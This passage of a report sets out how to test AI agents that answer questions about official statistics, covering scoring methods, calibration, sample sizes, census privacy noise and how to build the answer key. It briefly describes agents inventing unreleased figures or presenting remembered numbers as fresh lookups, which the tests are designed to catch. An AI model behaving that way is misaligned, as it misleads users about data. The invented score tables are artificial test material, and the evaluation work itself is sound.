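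| Small noisy count | How many children live on this block? | Give the published count with a range or warning | Treating the count as exact |
| Withheld figure | How many people work at this county's only brewery? | Say the agency withheld it and offer a broader figure | Reporting zero, guessing or working it out |
| Unreleased figure | What is this village's 2021–2025 poverty rate? (asked in December 2026) | Say it isn't out yet and give the newest one | Inventing it, or passing off an older figure as new |

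Each test question needs to be paired with a similar one that calls for a different response. For example, a question about a withheld brewery figure could be paired with one about a county where the figure is public. A question about a difference within the margin of error could be paired with one about a difference clearly larger than the margin. An agent that attaches the same warning to every answer would then fail one question in each pair.

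Testers should also make the database return an error for some questions. An agent passes if it says it couldn't reach the data, and fails if it gives a remembered figure as if it had just looked it up.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose an agent answers ten of these questions and states its confidence each time it gives an answer. These results are invented:

| Question | What the agent did | Confidence | Result |
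| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain lookup | Looked it up | 95% | Right |
| Plain lookup | Looked it up | 95% | Right |
| Revised figure | Looked it up on an old page | 95% | Wrong |
| Ambiguous place | Named the place it used | 95% | Right |
| Derived figure | Calculated and labeled it | 60% | Right |
| Difference within the margin | Named a winner | 60% | Wrong |
| Small noisy count | Gave a suitable range | 60% | Right |
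| Unreleased figure | Gave its own projection | 60% | Wrong |
| Withheld figure | Abstained and explained why | | Right |
| Plain lookup | Abstained | | Wrong |

Among questions that call for a given action, **accuracy by action** is the share on which the agent took that action and got the content right. Four questions called for a lookup, including the one about the revised figure. The agent looked up three but gave only two correct figures, so its lookup accuracy is 50%. Its abstention accuracy is also 50%, because it abstained on one of the two questions that called for it. The overall score of 60% doesn't show either result.

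To work out the **calibration error**, the tester groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group, and weights each gap by the group's share of all answers:

calibration error = sum of (group's share of answers × |share right − average confidence|)

Three of the four answers given with 95% confidence were right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 percentage points. Two of the four given with 60% confidence were right, so the gap is 10 points. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

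**Error rate against share answered** shows how the error rate changes if the agent answers only when it is fairly sure. The agent answered eight of the ten questions and got three wrong, an error rate of 37.5%. If it had answered only when it was at least 95% confident, it would have answered four questions and got one wrong, an error rate of 25%. A full test would plot the error rate and the share answered for every confidence level, so that people who need fewer errors can see how many answers they would give up.

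*LocalBench* shows why tests should count wrong answers as well as correct ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were both 6.2% accurate on county statistics, but GPT-4o answered only 39.8% of the questions, while GPT-4.1 answered all of them. If the 6.2% is a share of all questions, GPT-4o answered about 34% of them wrongly and GPT-4.1 about 94%.

Coverage is the share of an agent's ranges that contain the reference value. If the agent says its ranges have a 90% chance of being right, coverage should be close to 90%. Very wide ranges always contain the reference value, so testers also need the interval score, where lower is better. For a 90% range, the score is the range's width plus 20 times the distance by which it misses the reference value, if it does.

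Suppose the published counts for four blocks are 23, 24, 40 and 11, and the counts before privacy noise were 20, 25, 31 and 12. Three agents could do as follows:

| Agent's range | Coverage | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published count ± 5 | 75% | 30 |
| Published count ± 10 | 100% | 20 |
| Always 0 to 100 | 100% | 100 |

The first agent's range for the third block is 35 to 45, which misses 31 by 4, so the penalty is 10 + 20 × 4 = 90.

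Testers can't average scores in different units, because the score for a range for a state's population would outweigh the scores for every poverty rate. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) solves this by taking logarithms of all the numbers first. That doesn't work for small counts, which can be zero, because zero has no logarithm. Testers could instead divide each score by the score of a standard range, such as one calculated from the Census Bureau's simulations.

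### How many questions are enough?

Four ranges can't show whether coverage is really 90%. To measure it to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a tester needs

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 384

separate questions that call for a range. With 138, the result would be good to within about 5 points. If a test had 48 questions of each of the eight types, it would have 384 in total, but coverage for any one type would be uncertain by about 8.5 points.

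Large failures are easier to detect. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 forecasting questions, and the best model's ranges contained the answer 79.1% of the time. The sampling error is about 2.5 points, so bad luck can't explain the shortfall. (These were forecasts based on news articles, and an agent reading a published table should do much better.)

Asking the same question again adds less information than asking a new one. Necula ran 30 tasks three times each, which gave 90 results. If the correlation between runs of the same task were 0.5, those 90 results would give about as much information as 45 independent ones.

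### Testing ranges when the true count is secret

Coverage is easy to measure when the reference is a published figure. It is harder to measure for privacy noise, because the Census Bureau keeps secret the 2020 counts it had before adding the noise.

Testers can get around this with the 2010 census. The Census Bureau's *2010 Census Demonstration Data Products* explains that the Bureau ran its 2020 privacy system on the confidential 2010 answers. IPUMS NHGIS, a data project at the University of Minnesota, links the results to the tables that the Bureau originally published for 2010. A tester can show an agent a figure from the 2020 system, ask for a 90% range for the count before the system added noise, and check whether the range contains the originally published figure.

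Checking an agent's ranges against the 2010 figures works well for total population and the number of adults, because swapping, the privacy method used in 2010, left those counts unchanged. It works less well for race. The Census Bureau's *Coming Soon* calls the comparison "imperfect" because the 2010 tables contain the effects of swapping. If an agent's range for a block's Asian population doesn't include the 2010 figure, the error may be in the 2010 figure.

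Testers also need to choose the right version of the system. The Census Bureau has released trial runs since October 2019, according to its *Developing the DAS*, and the system changed a lot between them. In a comparison published by the National Academies, the original 2010 population of Corvallis, Oregon, was 54,462. A 2020 version of the system gave 54,318, 144 too low, but a 2022 version gave 54,455, only 7 too low. An agent that gives sensible ranges for the final system could fail a test based on the 2020 version.

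An agent with web access could also find the 2010 count online, so the tester should hide the place's name and turn off web search for these questions.

Synthetic populations avoid some of these problems. A tester can invent a town in which every resident's age and race are known, add noise the way the Bureau does, and repeat this hundreds of times. The Bureau's 50 simulations of the 2020 census could serve a similar purpose. They start from the published 2020 figures, so a tester can treat those figures as the true counts and ask the agent for a range based on a simulated count.

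The 2010 data can be used to test an agent's ranges on real places, but only for one census. Synthetic data can cover small racial groups, rounding and other privacy methods, but the result depends on how accurate the simulation is. Neither can show whether a range contains the number of people who actually lived in a place, because both leave out the people the census missed.

In either case, blocks in the same county are not independent, because the system adjusts their counts together. The 384 questions should therefore come from many counties.

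### Repeated, reworded and new questions

A tester should ask each question several times in separate conversations, then report both the agent's average accuracy and how many questions it got right every time. An agent that averages 80% might always get the same four fifths of the questions right, or it might get each question wrong a fifth of the time, and users would experience these very differently.

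Repeating a question also helps when testing the ranges a model gives. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) suggests that each answer may reflect only part of the model's uncertainty, so its ranges could vary between answers and be too narrow.

Asking the same question in different words shows whether an agent understands it or only recognizes a familiar phrase. "What is Flagstaff's poverty rate?" and "What share of people in Flagstaff are below the poverty line?" should produce the same figure. Majithia and colleagues based their wording on posts in online forums, because AI-written questions tend to be more formal than real ones. Translating the question is a harder version of this test. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tests models in several languages on official statistics for Nigeria, the UK and the US, which helps to distinguish gaps in a model's knowledge from difficulty with a language.

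A tester can check whether a model can fetch new data by asking about figures released after its training. Such questions are easy to write because statistical agencies publish on a schedule. In December 2026, for example, a tester could ask about the new one-year American Community Survey estimates for 2025.

The answer to a test question has to be newer than the model's training data, even if the question comes from a recent article. Qin and Andriushchenko took their questions from articles about events between September 2025 and January 2026, and tested only models trained on earlier data. One of their examples asks how much climate finance rich countries agreed to provide each year by 2035. Countries had settled on $300 billion in November 2024, so a model could have learned the answer in training. Running every question once without tools, much as Dotter and Shao did with survey data,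 would help find questions that a model can answer from memory.

The answer key also needs a date, because a revision during the test could cause a right answer to be marked wrong. Necula saved copies of the Eurostat data before the test and checked during the test that the live database still returned the same numbers.

Finally, some questions should stay secret. Developers can train on public ones, perhaps by accident, and an agent with web search might find the answer key. Majithia and colleagues released three sets of questions and kept a fourth secret. The figures will always be public, so a secret set must use unpublished combinations of place, year and measure. If an agent does much better on the public questions than on similar secret ones, it has probably seen the public ones.

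### Who should write the answer key?

Agency staff know the footnotes and revisions best, so they should write or check the reference answers. Four experts from Statistics Netherlands reviewed every question that a language model had drafted for the Dutch test, and rewrote or rejected some. Majithia and colleagues had people check a sample of only 100 of their 22,066 pairs, so more errors could remain in the rest.

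Even experts can make mistakes in an answer key. The Digital Corps team, for example, seems to have confused the highest rate with the highest number in its key for the Florida depression question. Two people should therefore work out each answer separately, using code that others can rerun. If their answers differ, the tester needs to know whether one of them made a mistake or the question is ambiguous.

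Agencies shouldn't have sole control of the test, because some promote their own AI tools, as the IMF does with StatGPT. The companies that build the models have an even stronger interest in the result. An independent group could keep the questions secret, grade the answers, and consult agency experts about the data.

Agency staff also aren't the best judges of what people mean by a word like "Flagstaff". For ambiguous questions, testers could ask a few dozen ordinary users what they would expect and accept any answer that clearly states one of the common readings.
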